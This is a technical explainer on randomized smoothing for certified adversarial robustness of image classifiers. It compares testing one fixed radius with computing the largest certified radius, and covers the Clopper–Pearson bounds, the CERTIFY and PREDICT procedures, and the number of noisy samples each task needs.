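# Testing one radius or finding the largest certified radius in randomized smoothing

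## What does a randomized smoothing certificate guarantee?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. It runs an existing model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the class that the model gives most often. The method is a response to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier return a different class. Researchers have documented since about 2013 that an attacker can usually find such a change. Many defences train the network to withstand known attacks, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the prediction.

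That size is the certified radius. For the Gaussian noise discussed here, it is a Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 25 levels each.

The proof depends on a probability that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so in practice a certificate is based on random samples and has a small chance of being wrong. One can use the samples either to test whether the prediction is stable within a radius fixed in advance or to find the largest radius they support. Both methods use the same theorem and the same statistical bound.

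### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing builds a smoothed classifier, g, from the original model, f, which is called the base classifier. The noise vector ε contains an independent Gaussian random number for each coordinate of an input x, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The smoothed classifier returns the class c that f is most likely to predict for x + ε. The probability that f predicts this class is the top-class probability, p_A. g is deterministic because it depends on the probabilities of the classes, not on any particular draw of the noise.

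Lecuyer and colleagues first proved that such a classifier is stable within some radius, and Li and colleagues improved the radius. The result now in general use comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. In its two-class form it reads as follows. If the base classifier returns class c_A under noise with probability at least p, and p is greater than 1/2, then

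g(x + δ) = c_A for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula works for any number of classes, since a class that keeps more than half the probability is always the most probable. A more general form also uses the probability of the runner-up class. Setting p = p_A gives the population radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This radius is 0 at p_A = 0.5, σ at about 0.841, 2σ at about 0.977 and 3σ at about 0.9987, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

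The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may be a network of any size or architecture. It also does not guarantee that c_A is the correct class. A smoothed classifier can misclassify an image and provably return the same wrong class everywhere within the certified radius.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof works by finding the least favourable base classifier. For a given perturbation δ, it compares two Gaussian distributions of equal width, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. We know only that f assigns c_A to a region with probability at least p_A under the first distribution. The smoothed classifier still predicts c_A at x + δ if that region has probability greater than one half under the second. The proof therefore needs to find the region that has probability p_A under the first distribution and the lowest possible probability under the second.

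To build it, one fills the region with the points that are cheapest in this sense, those where the density of the second cloud is smallest relative to the density of the first. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, this ratio has the form exp(a·δᵀz + b) with a = 1/σ², so it depends only on how far the point z lies in the direction of δ. The cheapest points therefore form a half-space, bounded by a flat surface perpendicular to δ. For the half-space to hold exactly p_A of the first cloud, the surface must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Seen from x + δ, the surface is closer by ‖δ‖, and the half-space holds

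Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the second cloud. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the theorem.

The same construction shows that we cannot certify a larger radius from p_A alone. For any perturbation longer than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the half-space classifier is consistent with everything known about f, but its smoothed prediction changes.

The step that singles out the half-space is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about testing which of two known distributions produced an observed point. In the smoothing proof, these are the noise distributions around x and x + δ. The base classifier serves as the test, and any class other than c_A counts as a decision for the shifted distribution. The test's false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A, and the population radius is the size of the shift that the best test with that false-alarm rate would detect half the time. This test is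 a thought experiment and uses no data. It is easily confused with the hypothesis tests that matter for choosing between one radius and the largest radius, but those use a finite number of votes as evidence that p_A exceeds a certain value.

### Estimating the top-class probability

No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, because that would require measuring how much of a Gaussian distribution, in a space with one dimension per pixel value, falls where the network returns c_A. It is simpler to run the base classifier on n copies of the image, each with independently drawn Gaussian noise, and count the number k that it classifies as c_A. Each copy is an independent trial that succeeds with probability p_A, so k follows a binomial distribution.

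The radius must be computed from a lower confidence bound L, a number calculated from the votes that exceeds p_A with probability at most α. Here α is the allowed probability of a type I error, which means certifying too large a radius. The observed share k/n cannot replace p_A in the formula because it is above p_A about half the time, and the formula then returns a larger radius than p_A supports.

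The standard choice is the bound of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives the definition in this form:

L = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α }.

L is the lower end of the values of p that remain after discarding every value under which k or more votes would have probability α or less. If L is larger than the true p_A, then p_A was discarded, so the observed count was in the top α of its distribution, which happens with probability at most α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting image fingerprints from evasion, gives an equivalent formula for computing L: it is the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, or 0 if k = 0.

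Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to c_A and α = 0.001. The observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 2.33σ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.989, which gives a radius of 2.29σ.

When all n votes agree, the bound is α^(1/n). With 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, that is 0.99993, so no input can receive a radius above about 3.81σ, however stable it really is. Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images, reflect this limit. At σ = 0.25, where the largest possible radius is 0.95, they certified 25% of the test images correctly at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0.

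Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson interval exact, meaning that its error probability never exceeds α, though it is often smaller. There are only n + 1 possible counts, and so at most n + 1 possible bounds. Voráček points out that the error probability can therefore equal α for at most n + 1 values of p_A. It is zero for any p_A above α^(1/n), because no count gives a bound that high. Voráček randomizes the bound slightly so that its error probability is exactly α for every p_A, which increases the certified radius most when p_A is close to 1.

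### CERTIFY, line by line

The algorithm that turns this into a certificate is CERTIFY, also from Cohen and colleagues. Its inputs are the base classifier, σ, x, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and α. It has five steps:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run the base classifier on them and count the votes for each class.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the guess ĉ_A.
3. Draw n fresh noisy copies and count the votes again.
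4. Compute the lower confidence bound L from the number of fresh votes for ĉ_A, at confidence 1 − α.
5. If L > 1/2, return ĉ_A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

The usual settings are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. A later section covers how much computation the 100,000 runs of the network require. The procedure has hardly changed since 2019. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, still describes a small pilot sample followed by a much larger one as typical practice.

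The class is picked on one sample and its share measured on another because the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a class chosen before looking at the votes. If the same votes were used for both steps, the winner would tend to be a class that got more votes in that sample than its true share would predict. Suppose two classes split the noisy copies of an input almost exactly in half. The bound wrongly clears 1/2 with probability at most α for a class named in advance, but that probability can reach 2α for whichever class comes out ahead, because an unusually high count for either class can cause the error. Measuring the share on fresh votes avoids this problem without any correction to α.

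The first sample doesn't have to be large either, because a wrong guess there does little harm. Suppose c_A has a probability of 70%, but another class gets the most votes in the first sample of 100. That class has a probability of at most 30%, so its bound from 100,000 fresh votes will almost certainly be far below 1/2, and CERTIFY will abstain. The overall guarantee follows because, with probability at least 1 − α, L is no larger than the true probability of ĉ_A. If that holds and L exceeds 1/2, then ĉ_A is the top class and the theorem applies with p = L.

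Abstention means that the samples did not settle the question and is not evidence that the input is fragile. It occurs when the guess in step 2 is wrong, when p_A is too close to 1/2, or when p_A is below 1/2 because the noisy copies are split among several classes. At the usual settings, ĉ_A needs roughly 50,490 of the 100,000 votes to avoid abstention. In the last case, the smoothed classifier still has a definite prediction, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that a certificate based on the runner-up class can sometimes give a positive radius.

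The confidence level 1 − α describes the CERTIFY procedure in the frequentist sense. At α = 0.001, the expected number of unsupported radii across 10,000 certified images is at most ten. Once CERTIFY has returned a radius for a particular image, p_A either supports that radius or does not, so 99.9% is not the probability that it does.

A further limit, which matters more in deployment, is that the certificate applies to g, which cannot be computed exactly. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) stress in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* that a working system takes a majority vote over finitely many noisy copies of the input, so its answer near a decision boundary can vary from one call to the next. Cohen and colleagues handle this with a second algorithm, PREDICT, which returns a class only if it leads the runner-up by a statistically significant margin and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet, a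 large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of ordinary test images with 100 votes and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention more frequent, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may leave c_A with barely more than half the probability, and PREDICT will then abstain most of the time. The certificate therefore guarantees that g's answer will not change within the radius, but not that the sampled system will return an answer.

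### Three radii

It is easy to speak of "the" radius of an input when there are three.

The actual radius is the distance from x to the nearest point where the smoothed prediction changes. Delattre and colleagues define it as the infimum of the sizes ε for which some perturbation of length at most ε makes the classifier return a different label from a given one, which here is g's prediction at x. The population radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), is the radius the theorem would guarantee if p_A were known. CERTIFY returns the maximum certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(L). *RRISE* (2026), on predicting smoothed probabilities with a trained network, uses the term "high probability radius" for this radius.

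By the theorem, the actual radius is never smaller than the population radius. The population radius is at least as large as the maximum certified radius whenever L ≤ p_A, because Φ⁻¹ is increasing. The only statistical risk is that this condition fails, which happens with probability at most α.

The gap between the actual radius and the population radius depends on the shape of the base classifier's decision regions. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, the two radii are equal. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a case on the number line where the actual radius is infinite and the population radius is arbitrarily small. With σ = 1, let the base classifier return −1 on the interval from −0.613 to 0.613 and +1 everywhere else. Noise centred on 0 falls outside the interval about 54% of the time, so the smoothed prediction at 0 is +1 and the population radius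 is only 0.1. But noise centred anywhere else falls inside the interval even less often, so the smoothed prediction is +1 on the whole line. Taking more samples at 0 would not reveal this, because the votes can be used to estimate p_A but don't show where the noisy copies classified as −1 lie.

Real networks fall somewhere between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a gradient-based search. For correctly classified and certified images, they found a class-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius 17% of the time, and within twice the radius 53% of the time. On 200 ImageNet images, Maho and colleagues' attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii, but these attacks used only the classifier's decisions and at most 2,000 queries. A successful attack shows that the actual radius is no larger than the perturbation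 it found, and a weak attack may find one much larger than necessary. The factor of 30 therefore probably reflects the attacks more than the certificates. The two experiments also used different networks and noise levels.

The maximum certified radius differs from the population radius only because the number of votes is finite. If p_A is exactly 0.99 and 99,000 of 100,000 votes go to c_A, the population radius is 2.33σ and the maximum certified radius is 2.29σ. More votes bring L closer to p_A, so the gap can be made as small as the available compute allows.

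## How does testing one radius differ from computing the largest one?

The fixed-radius test takes a radius r as input and either certifies it or abstains, while the other task takes no r and returns the largest radius it can certify. If the number of votes is fixed in advance, the test certifies r exactly when the largest certified radius is at least r.

Testing one radius, which gives a yes-or-no answer, is older than randomized smoothing. Cohen and colleagues describe exact verifiers, which check whether any perturbation up to a given radius changes a classifier's prediction on an input. Voráček calls certifying a given radius by far the most common setting in the robustness literature.

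### Definitions

Both tasks begin as CERTIFY does, by choosing a class ĉ_A from a pilot sample and counting its votes k on n fresh noisy copies of the input. The probability that the base classifier returns ĉ_A on a noisy copy is p_A, which is at most 1/2 if the pilot sample picked a class other than the most probable one.

By the smoothing theorem, radius r is safe if σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is greater than r, or equivalently if p_A is greater than the radius threshold Φ(r/σ). The fixed-radius test therefore has the null hypothesis

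H₀: p_A ≤ Φ(r/σ).

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test keeps unless the data contradict it strongly enough. This test rejects H₀ when k reaches a critical value c(r), the smallest count c for which

P(Binomial(n, Φ(r/σ)) ≥ c) ≤ α.

The formula uses only the largest p_A that H₀ allows, because any smaller p_A makes high counts less likely. The type I error therefore stays at or below α for every p_A under H₀. If the test rejects H₀, it returns yes, meaning that the smoothed classifier predicts ĉ_A for every perturbation shorter than r. Otherwise, it abstains.

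To find the largest certified radius, the algorithm computes the lower confidence bound L from the same k and n, and returns R = σΦ⁻¹(L) if L is above 1/2.

### Why the answers agree

Let T(p) be the probability of k or more votes out of n if the top-class probability were p. For any k of at least 1, T rises continuously from 0 to 1 as p does. The Clopper–Pearson bound L is the point where T(p) crosses α, so T(p) ≤ α exactly when p ≤ L. The following four statements are then equivalent:

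1. The test at r rejects H₀, meaning k ≥ c(r).
2. T(Φ(r/σ)) ≤ α.
3. Φ(r/σ) ≤ L.
4. r ≤ σΦ⁻¹(L) = R.

Statements 1 and 2 are equivalent by the definition of the critical value. Statement 3 follows from 2 because T is increasing, and 4 follows from 3 because Φ is increasing. The quantity in statement 2 is the p-value of the test, the probability of a count at least this high when p_A equals the threshold.

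Whether a test rejects when the p-value equals α matters only at r = R, where the p-value is exactly α. The test certifies this radius if it rejects at equality, but not if it requires a smaller p-value. CERTIFY follows the stricter convention at radius zero, since it abstains when L equals 1/2.

This is a case of a general duality between tests and confidence intervals. *Duality between confidence sets and hypothesis tests*, a set of course notes from Berkeley, proves the general result. If every possible value of a parameter has a test with error at most α, the values that the tests do not reject form a confidence set. The true value is missing from this set only if its own test wrongly rejects it, which happens with probability at most α. For one-sided binomial tests, the lower end of the set is L. Shaw (2019), in *Statistical Inference Lecture Five*, states the correspondence as a theorem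 and uses it to derive an interval for the mean of a normal distribution. Since only the test of the true value can cause an error, a single L is valid for all radii at once.

The maximum certified radius is the largest r that passes the fixed-radius test. For Gaussian noise, the formula σΦ⁻¹(L) gives it directly, but one can also search for it. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) uses bisection, which repeatedly halves a range of candidate radii using the fixed-radius check and returns the lower end of the last range. Every check uses the same bound on p_A, so the search needs only extra arithmetic and no further runs of the network. Limited numerical precision can make the check reject a feasible radius, but not accept an infeasible one.

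If the number of votes n is fixed, choosing r before sampling does not make the test more sensitive than a bound that covers every radius. For any two values of p_A, a higher count is stronger evidence for the larger one, so the most powerful test at any threshold is one that rejects for high counts. Voráček uses this argument, which is again the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that the randomized Clopper–Pearson bound is optimal. The ordinary bound is slightly looser because counts are whole numbers, and the ordinary fixed-radius test is slightly less powerful for the same reason.

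### 900 votes out of 1,000

Suppose σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and 900 of 1,000 fresh votes go to ĉ_A. The lower confidence bound is the 0.001-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters 900 and 101:

L ≈ 0.8675.

The maximum certified radius is then

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.8675) ≈ 0.5 × 1.115 ≈ 0.557.

At r = 0.5, the threshold for p_A is Φ(0.5/0.5) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.841, and the critical value is 877 votes. The observed 900 votes are well above that. If p_A were 0.841, a count this high would occur about once in 20 million samples.

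At r = 0.6, the threshold is Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.885 and the critical value is 916, so the test abstains with 900 votes. The observed share of 0.9 is above the threshold, but if p_A were 0.885, 900 or more votes would occur about 7% of the time, which exceeds α = 0.1%.

Both results agree with R ≈ 0.557, which lies between the two radii. The critical values, 877 and 916, are also the smallest counts at which the maximum certified radius reaches 0.5 and 0.6, respectively.

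### What "no" means

A failed test doesn't show that the input is vulnerable. In the example, p_A might well be 0.9, which would make the population radius 0.64 and justify a radius of 0.6. Yet the count from 1,000 votes would reach the critical value of 916 only about 5% of the time, so the type II error at r = 0.6 would be about 95%. In that case, the abstention mostly means that the sample is too small.

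A "no" would not prove that an input is vulnerable, even with an unlimited number of votes. Cohen and colleagues class randomized smoothing as a conservative method, meaning that it may fail to certify an input even when no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. They give an extreme example, a one-dimensional classifier whose actual radius is infinite but whose population radius is only 0.1. A "no" from an exact verifier means that some perturbation within the radius changes the prediction.

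Part of this conservatism comes from using p_A alone and ignoring the runner-up class. Delattre and colleagues note that including the runner-up helps mainly at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61 by bounding both classes' probabilities and dividing the allowed error between them. Some inputs that fail the test with p_A alone would therefore pass with both bounds, without any change to the network.

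A two-sided procedure can return a more informative negative answer. Besides the lower bound L, it computes an upper confidence bound U, which falls below p_A with probability at most β. If U is below the radius threshold, p_A is too, at confidence 1 − β. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use this to abandon inputs that are not worth more samples. With 900 of 1,000 votes and β = 0.001, U is about 0.927, which corresponds to a radius of about 0.73. The three possible outcomes are then as follows:

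| Radius r | Radius threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.841 | Certified, because L is above the threshold |
| 0.6 | 0.885 | Undecided, because the threshold lies between L and U |
| 0.75 | 0.933 | Not certifiable by this method, because U is below the threshold |

More votes might change the outcome at a radius of 0.6, but almost certainly not at 0.75, where certification would need a different noise level, a better base classifier or a stronger theorem. Horváth and colleagues carefully state that their procedure stops early only if it is confident that robustness at r "can not be shown". Voráček describes the type II error as the probability of "incorrectly claiming non-robustness", which is too strong if taken literally, because votes around x can show only that p_A is below the threshold. Showing that the classifier is not robust requires finding a perturbation that changes its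 prediction.

### PREDICT and the test at radius zero

At r = 0 the radius threshold is 1/2, so the fixed-radius test only checks that ĉ_A has a majority. Passing it establishes the smoothed classifier's prediction at x but guarantees no protection against perturbations. A class can be the prediction without a majority, for example with a probability of 40% when no other class exceeds 30%.

Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT algorithm instead tests the top class's lead over the runner-up. It counts the votes n_A and n_B for these two classes, ignores all others, and checks whether a fair coin tossed n_A + n_B times could plausibly have produced such an uneven split. PREDICT returns the top class only if the two-sided p-value is at most α.

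The test comes from *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016), which illustrates it with a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans. Donald Trump led with 276 respondents (31%), followed by Ted Cruz with 214 (24%). If the two had equal support, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.006. Trump's lead is therefore significant at the 5% level, although a test for whether he had a majority would have failed.

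PREDICT uses the same votes to pick the leading class and to test it, whereas CERTIFY picks the class with a separate pilot sample. PREDICT's two-sided p-value accounts for the reuse by counting a chance lead for either class. Hung and Fithian show that no further correction is necessary, however many classes there are, and that a one-sided test would be enough if an independent sample had picked the winner. The two-sided test requires only slightly more votes for the leader. With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, PREDICT needs 67, and a one-sided test on fresh votes would need 66.

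The proof for whole-number counts has a flaw. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that if several groups can tie for first place, the error rate among cases that a particular group wins can exceed α. Its counterexample has three groups with only four trials each. Cohen and colleagues' proof for PREDICT relies on the flawed step, but ties among three leading classes are rare with hundreds of votes, so the practical effect is probably negligible.

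In their ImageNet experiment with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues also recorded how often PREDICT returns the correct label:

| Votes per image | Abstained | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 65% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 69% | 30% |

When only two classes receive votes, the leader needs 67% of 100 votes for PREDICT to return it, but only about 51.7% of 10,000. More votes therefore settle most of the close cases. As abstentions fell by 11 percentage points, correct answers rose by only 4 points and incorrect ones by 7. The smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained at 100 votes.

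These figures are for ordinary test images and describe how often a sampled system answers at x. An image on which PREDICT answers may still have a maximum certified radius close to zero, or no certified radius if the leading class has no majority.

### When the number of votes can vary

The two tasks are equivalent for one sample of a size chosen in advance. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and one only needs to certify r = 0.1. The radius threshold is then 0.579, and 74 votes out of 100 are enough to pass. If ĉ_A received 90 of 100 votes, r = 0.1 would be certified, just as it would be with 900 of 1,000. However, the maximum certified radius would be about 0.38 instead of 0.557.

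A fixed number of votes n can be too large for some inputs and too small for others. Voráček points out that 10 votes may be enough to see that an input cannot be certified at r, in which case the other 99,990 of the usual 100,000 are wasted. In a close case, 100,000 may be too few, but the procedure has already used up its allowed error α, so it cannot simply draw more votes and test again. A procedure that decides when to stop as the votes come in must correct for checking them repeatedly.

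With such a correction, the fixed-radius test can stop as soon as the votes show which side of the threshold p_A is on. Computing the largest radius has no comparable stopping point, because more votes keep bringing L closer to p_A. The two tasks therefore differ only when the number of votes can depend on which task is being done.

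## How many noisy samples does each task need?

Nearly all the computation for a certificate goes into running the base classifier on noisy copies of the input. With the usual 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. *RRISE* notes that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

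A fixed-radius test can need anywhere from about a hundred votes to millions, depending mainly on the margin between the chosen radius and the population radius. The examples below use α = 0.001 and an input with p_A = 0.95, whose population radius is 1.645σ.

### The cost of testing one radius

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that checks the evidence after every observation and stops once it is strong enough. In smoothing, the test compares the hypothesis that the top-class probability is p_A = 0.95 with the hypothesis that it equals the radius threshold q = Φ(r/σ). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the votes so far under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. Each vote for ĉ_A multiplies the ratio by p_A/q, and each other vote multiplies it by (1 − p_A)/(1 − q). The test certifies r when the ratio reaches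 1/α, which is 1,000 here. If the true probability is q or lower, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so the type I error stays within its limit.

The expected number of votes is easier to see on a logarithmic scale, where the multiplications become additions. At r = σ, the threshold is 0.841. A vote for ĉ_A then adds 0.1215 to the logarithm of the ratio, any other vote subtracts 1.1547, and the test stops at ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91. Since 95% of the votes go to ĉ_A, the average gain per vote is

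0.95 × 0.1215 − 0.05 × 1.1547 ≈ 0.0577.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true vote probability and the threshold, a measure of how easily samples can tell the two apart. Its general form is

KL(p_A, q) = p_A ln(p_A/q) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when p_A equals q and grows as they move apart. By Wald's identity, which the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) prove, the expected total gain equals the expected number of votes times the average gain per vote. The test therefore needs on average about

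ln(1/α) / KL(p_A, Φ(r/σ))

votes. At r = σ, this is 6.91/0.0577, or about 120. The last vote can carry the total slightly past 6.91, but never by more than 0.1215, so the true average is at most 122.

The cost rises steeply as r approaches the population radius:

| Radius tested | Radius threshold | KL divergence | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.8413 | 0.0577 | 120 |
| 1.5σ | 0.9332 | 0.00247 | 2,800 |
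| 1.6σ | 0.9452 | 0.000229 | 30,200 |
| 1.64σ | 0.9495 | 0.00000264 | 2.6 million |

When p_A is close to the threshold q, the divergence is approximately (p_A − q)²/(2p_A(1 − p_A)), so halving the distance between them means the test needs about four times as many samples. The allowed error α matters much less because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Reducing α from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds only a third more samples.

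The same calculation gives the number of samples needed for a negative answer. At r = 2σ, the threshold is 0.977, which is above p_A. A test that stops once the votes are 1,000 times as likely under p_A = 0.95 as under p_A = 0.977 takes about 550 votes on average, and it wrongly rules out the radius with probability at most 0.001. A fixed-radius test therefore needs few samples whether r is well above or well below the population radius.

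Nobody can run this test, because computing the likelihood ratio requires knowing p_A in advance, but it gives a lower limit on the average number of votes needed. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for deciding between two given probabilities, no test with the same or smaller error probabilities needs fewer observations on average. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves a more general lower bound. In the smoothing problem, it applies to any test that has a type I error of at most α for every p_A up to the threshold and eventually certifies r for every p_A above it. Such a test needs at least ln(1/α)/KL votes on average, where KL is the divergence from p_A to the threshold, the nearest value allowed under the null hypothesis. The figures in the table are therefore minimums.

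A practical test has to learn p_A from the votes, which requires extra votes. Agrawal and colleagues show that if α stays fixed while p_A approaches the threshold, the expected number of votes generally has to grow in proportion to (1/KL) ln ln(1/KL), slightly faster than 1/KL. Voráček uses Wald's test with known p_A as an unattainable ideal for judging practical algorithms, which a later section covers.

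### The cost of finding the largest radius

The number of noisy samples needed to find the largest certified radius depends on the required precision, which is the distance d allowed between that radius and the population radius.

The lower confidence bound L is typically below p_A by about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). The square root is the standard deviation of the observed share of votes, and z = 3.09 is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.001. Multiplying this gap by the slope of σΦ⁻¹(p) at p_A gives the approximate reduction in the radius. The slope is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the standard normal density. At p_A = 0.95, the density is 0.103 and the slope is 9.70σ, so lowering the bound by 0.01 reduces the radius by about 0.097σ.

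The shortfall in the radius is then approximately

9.70σ × 3.09 × √(0.95 × 0.05/n) ≈ 6.53σ/√n,

and the number of votes needed for a shortfall of d is (6.53σ/d)². A shortfall of 0.05σ takes about 17,000 votes. Reducing it to 0.01σ takes about 426,000, because five times the precision costs 25 times as many votes. These figures describe a run in which the observed share happens to equal p_A. About half of all runs do worse.

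*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approximation but with z = 3.29, the value for a two-sided interval, which raises the estimated number of votes by about 13%. It also averages the loss in radius over a test set. If nearly all inputs have p_A above 0.7, the average certified radius falls short of its limit by a fraction of about 1.64z/√n. With 100,000 votes, that is 1.7%, which leaves considerable room to trade radius for speed.

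The more stable an input is, the more votes it takes to measure its radius to a given precision. Keeping the shortfall to 0.05σ takes about 53,000 votes at p_A = 0.99 and about 340,000 at p_A = 0.999. As p_A approaches 1, the observed share varies less, but the slope of the radius with respect to p_A grows faster than that variation shrinks, reaching almost 300σ at p_A = 0.999.

How many fewer votes are needed when r is fixed therefore depends on the margin. If r = σ is enough, a test needs about 120 votes, while measuring the radius to within 0.05σ needs 17,000. At r = 1.6σ, which is 0.045σ below the population radius, fixing r no longer reduces the number of votes. Wald's test needs 30,200 votes there, while a fixed sample of about 21,200 votes gives a radius that typically falls short of the population radius by the same 0.045σ.

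However, a fixed sample of 21,200 votes certifies 1.6σ in only about half of all runs, whereas Wald's test eventually certifies it with probability 1. A fixed sample would need about 82,000 votes to reduce the type II error, the probability of failing to certify a radius that p_A supports, to 0.001. Compared with that, stopping early still saves more than half the votes, but the reduction is much smaller than at r = σ.

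### When every vote agrees

The largest radius that n votes can ever support is the one they give when all of them go to ĉ_A. If the top-class probability were p, this result would have probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p at which that probability equals α, so L = α^(1/n) and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). To reach a radius r, one therefore needs

n ≥ ln(1/α) / ln(1/Φ(r/σ)).

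This is Wald's formula with p_A = 1, since the divergence then reduces to ln(1/q). For α = 0.001, the minimum sample sizes are:

| Certified radius | Lower bound required | Minimum votes, all for ĉ_A |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.84134 | 40 |
| 2σ | 0.97725 | 301 |
| 3σ | 0.99865 | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 0.99997 | 218,105 |

Cohen and colleagues give the last figure as about 10⁵, which is right only to the nearest power of ten. With 100,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.81σ.

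The radius grows so slowly because the Gaussian distribution has very little probability in its tails. After 100,000 unanimous votes, the base classifier might still return another class on about 7 in 100,000 noisy copies, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Ten times as many unanimous votes reduce that rate to about 7 in a million but increase the radius only to 4.35σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes.

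This cap explains why, as Cohen and colleagues observe, their certified-accuracy curves fall gradually and then plummet to zero. These curves plot the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified at radius r or more. With 100,000 votes, inputs with population radii of 4σ and 10σ both get a certified radius of at most 3.81σ, so the most stable inputs cluster at or just below the cap. The drop results from the sample size and doesn't mean that the classifier suddenly becomes fragile at that distance.

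The cap also limits which radii are worth testing. With 100 votes, the cap is about 1.50σ, so a fixed-radius test at 1.6σ would abstain on every input, even if all 100 votes were for the same class.

### Softening the cap with a randomized bound

The randomized Clopper–Pearson bound that Voráček proposes uses the full allowed error α for every p_A, which also softens the cap. It is based on an idea that Stevens published in 1950. One draws a number W uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the votes, and computes

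L_W = inf { p : P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) > α }.

When W = 1, the randomized bound equals the ordinary bound for k votes. As W decreases, it rises towards the ordinary bound for k + 1 votes. The randomized bound is therefore never lower than the ordinary one, and it can also take the values between the ordinary bound's n + 1 possible values.

An example from Voráček shows why the randomized bound is valid. With n = 2 and α = 0.05, the ordinary bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224, depending on whether ĉ_A gets zero, one or two votes. If the true probability is 0.5, the ordinary bound never exceeds it. The randomized bound exceeds 0.5 only if both votes go to ĉ_A, which has probability 0.25, and W is below 0.2. This happens with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, exactly the allowed error.

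When all n votes agree, the randomized bound is (α/W)^(1/n). For 100,000 votes, W = 0.5 raises the certified radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, W = 0.1 raises it to 3.91σ, and W = 0.01 raises it to 4.07σ. The sudden drop in the certified-accuracy curve becomes a short slope, but most inputs gain little. If W is 0.001 or less, no value of p below 1 satisfies the condition, and the formula returns an infinite radius. This happens once in 1,000 draws, which is within the allowed error, but few users would trust such a certificate.

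Kabaila (2013), in *On randomized confidence intervals for the binomial probability*, describes two standard objections to randomized intervals: two scientists with the same data will get different intervals, and the result depends on a random number that has nothing to do with the problem. The first objection matters less in randomized smoothing, because two runs on the same image already use different noise and usually return different radii. A more practical concern is that someone could keep redrawing W, without running the network again, until it gave a large radius. Kabaila considers having a reputable organisation run a website that issues each random number and keeps a permanent public record of it, which would also help here.

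### The type II error implied by 100,000 votes

The usual settings fix α and the number of votes n, but not the type II error β. Voráček points out that β is then implicit and often far smaller than necessary. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed share of votes falls at least ε below the true probability is at most exp(−2nε²). In his example, the true probability is 0.5 and the task is to decide whether it is above or below 0.4. With 1,000 votes, the probability of a wrong decision is at most about 2 in a billion.

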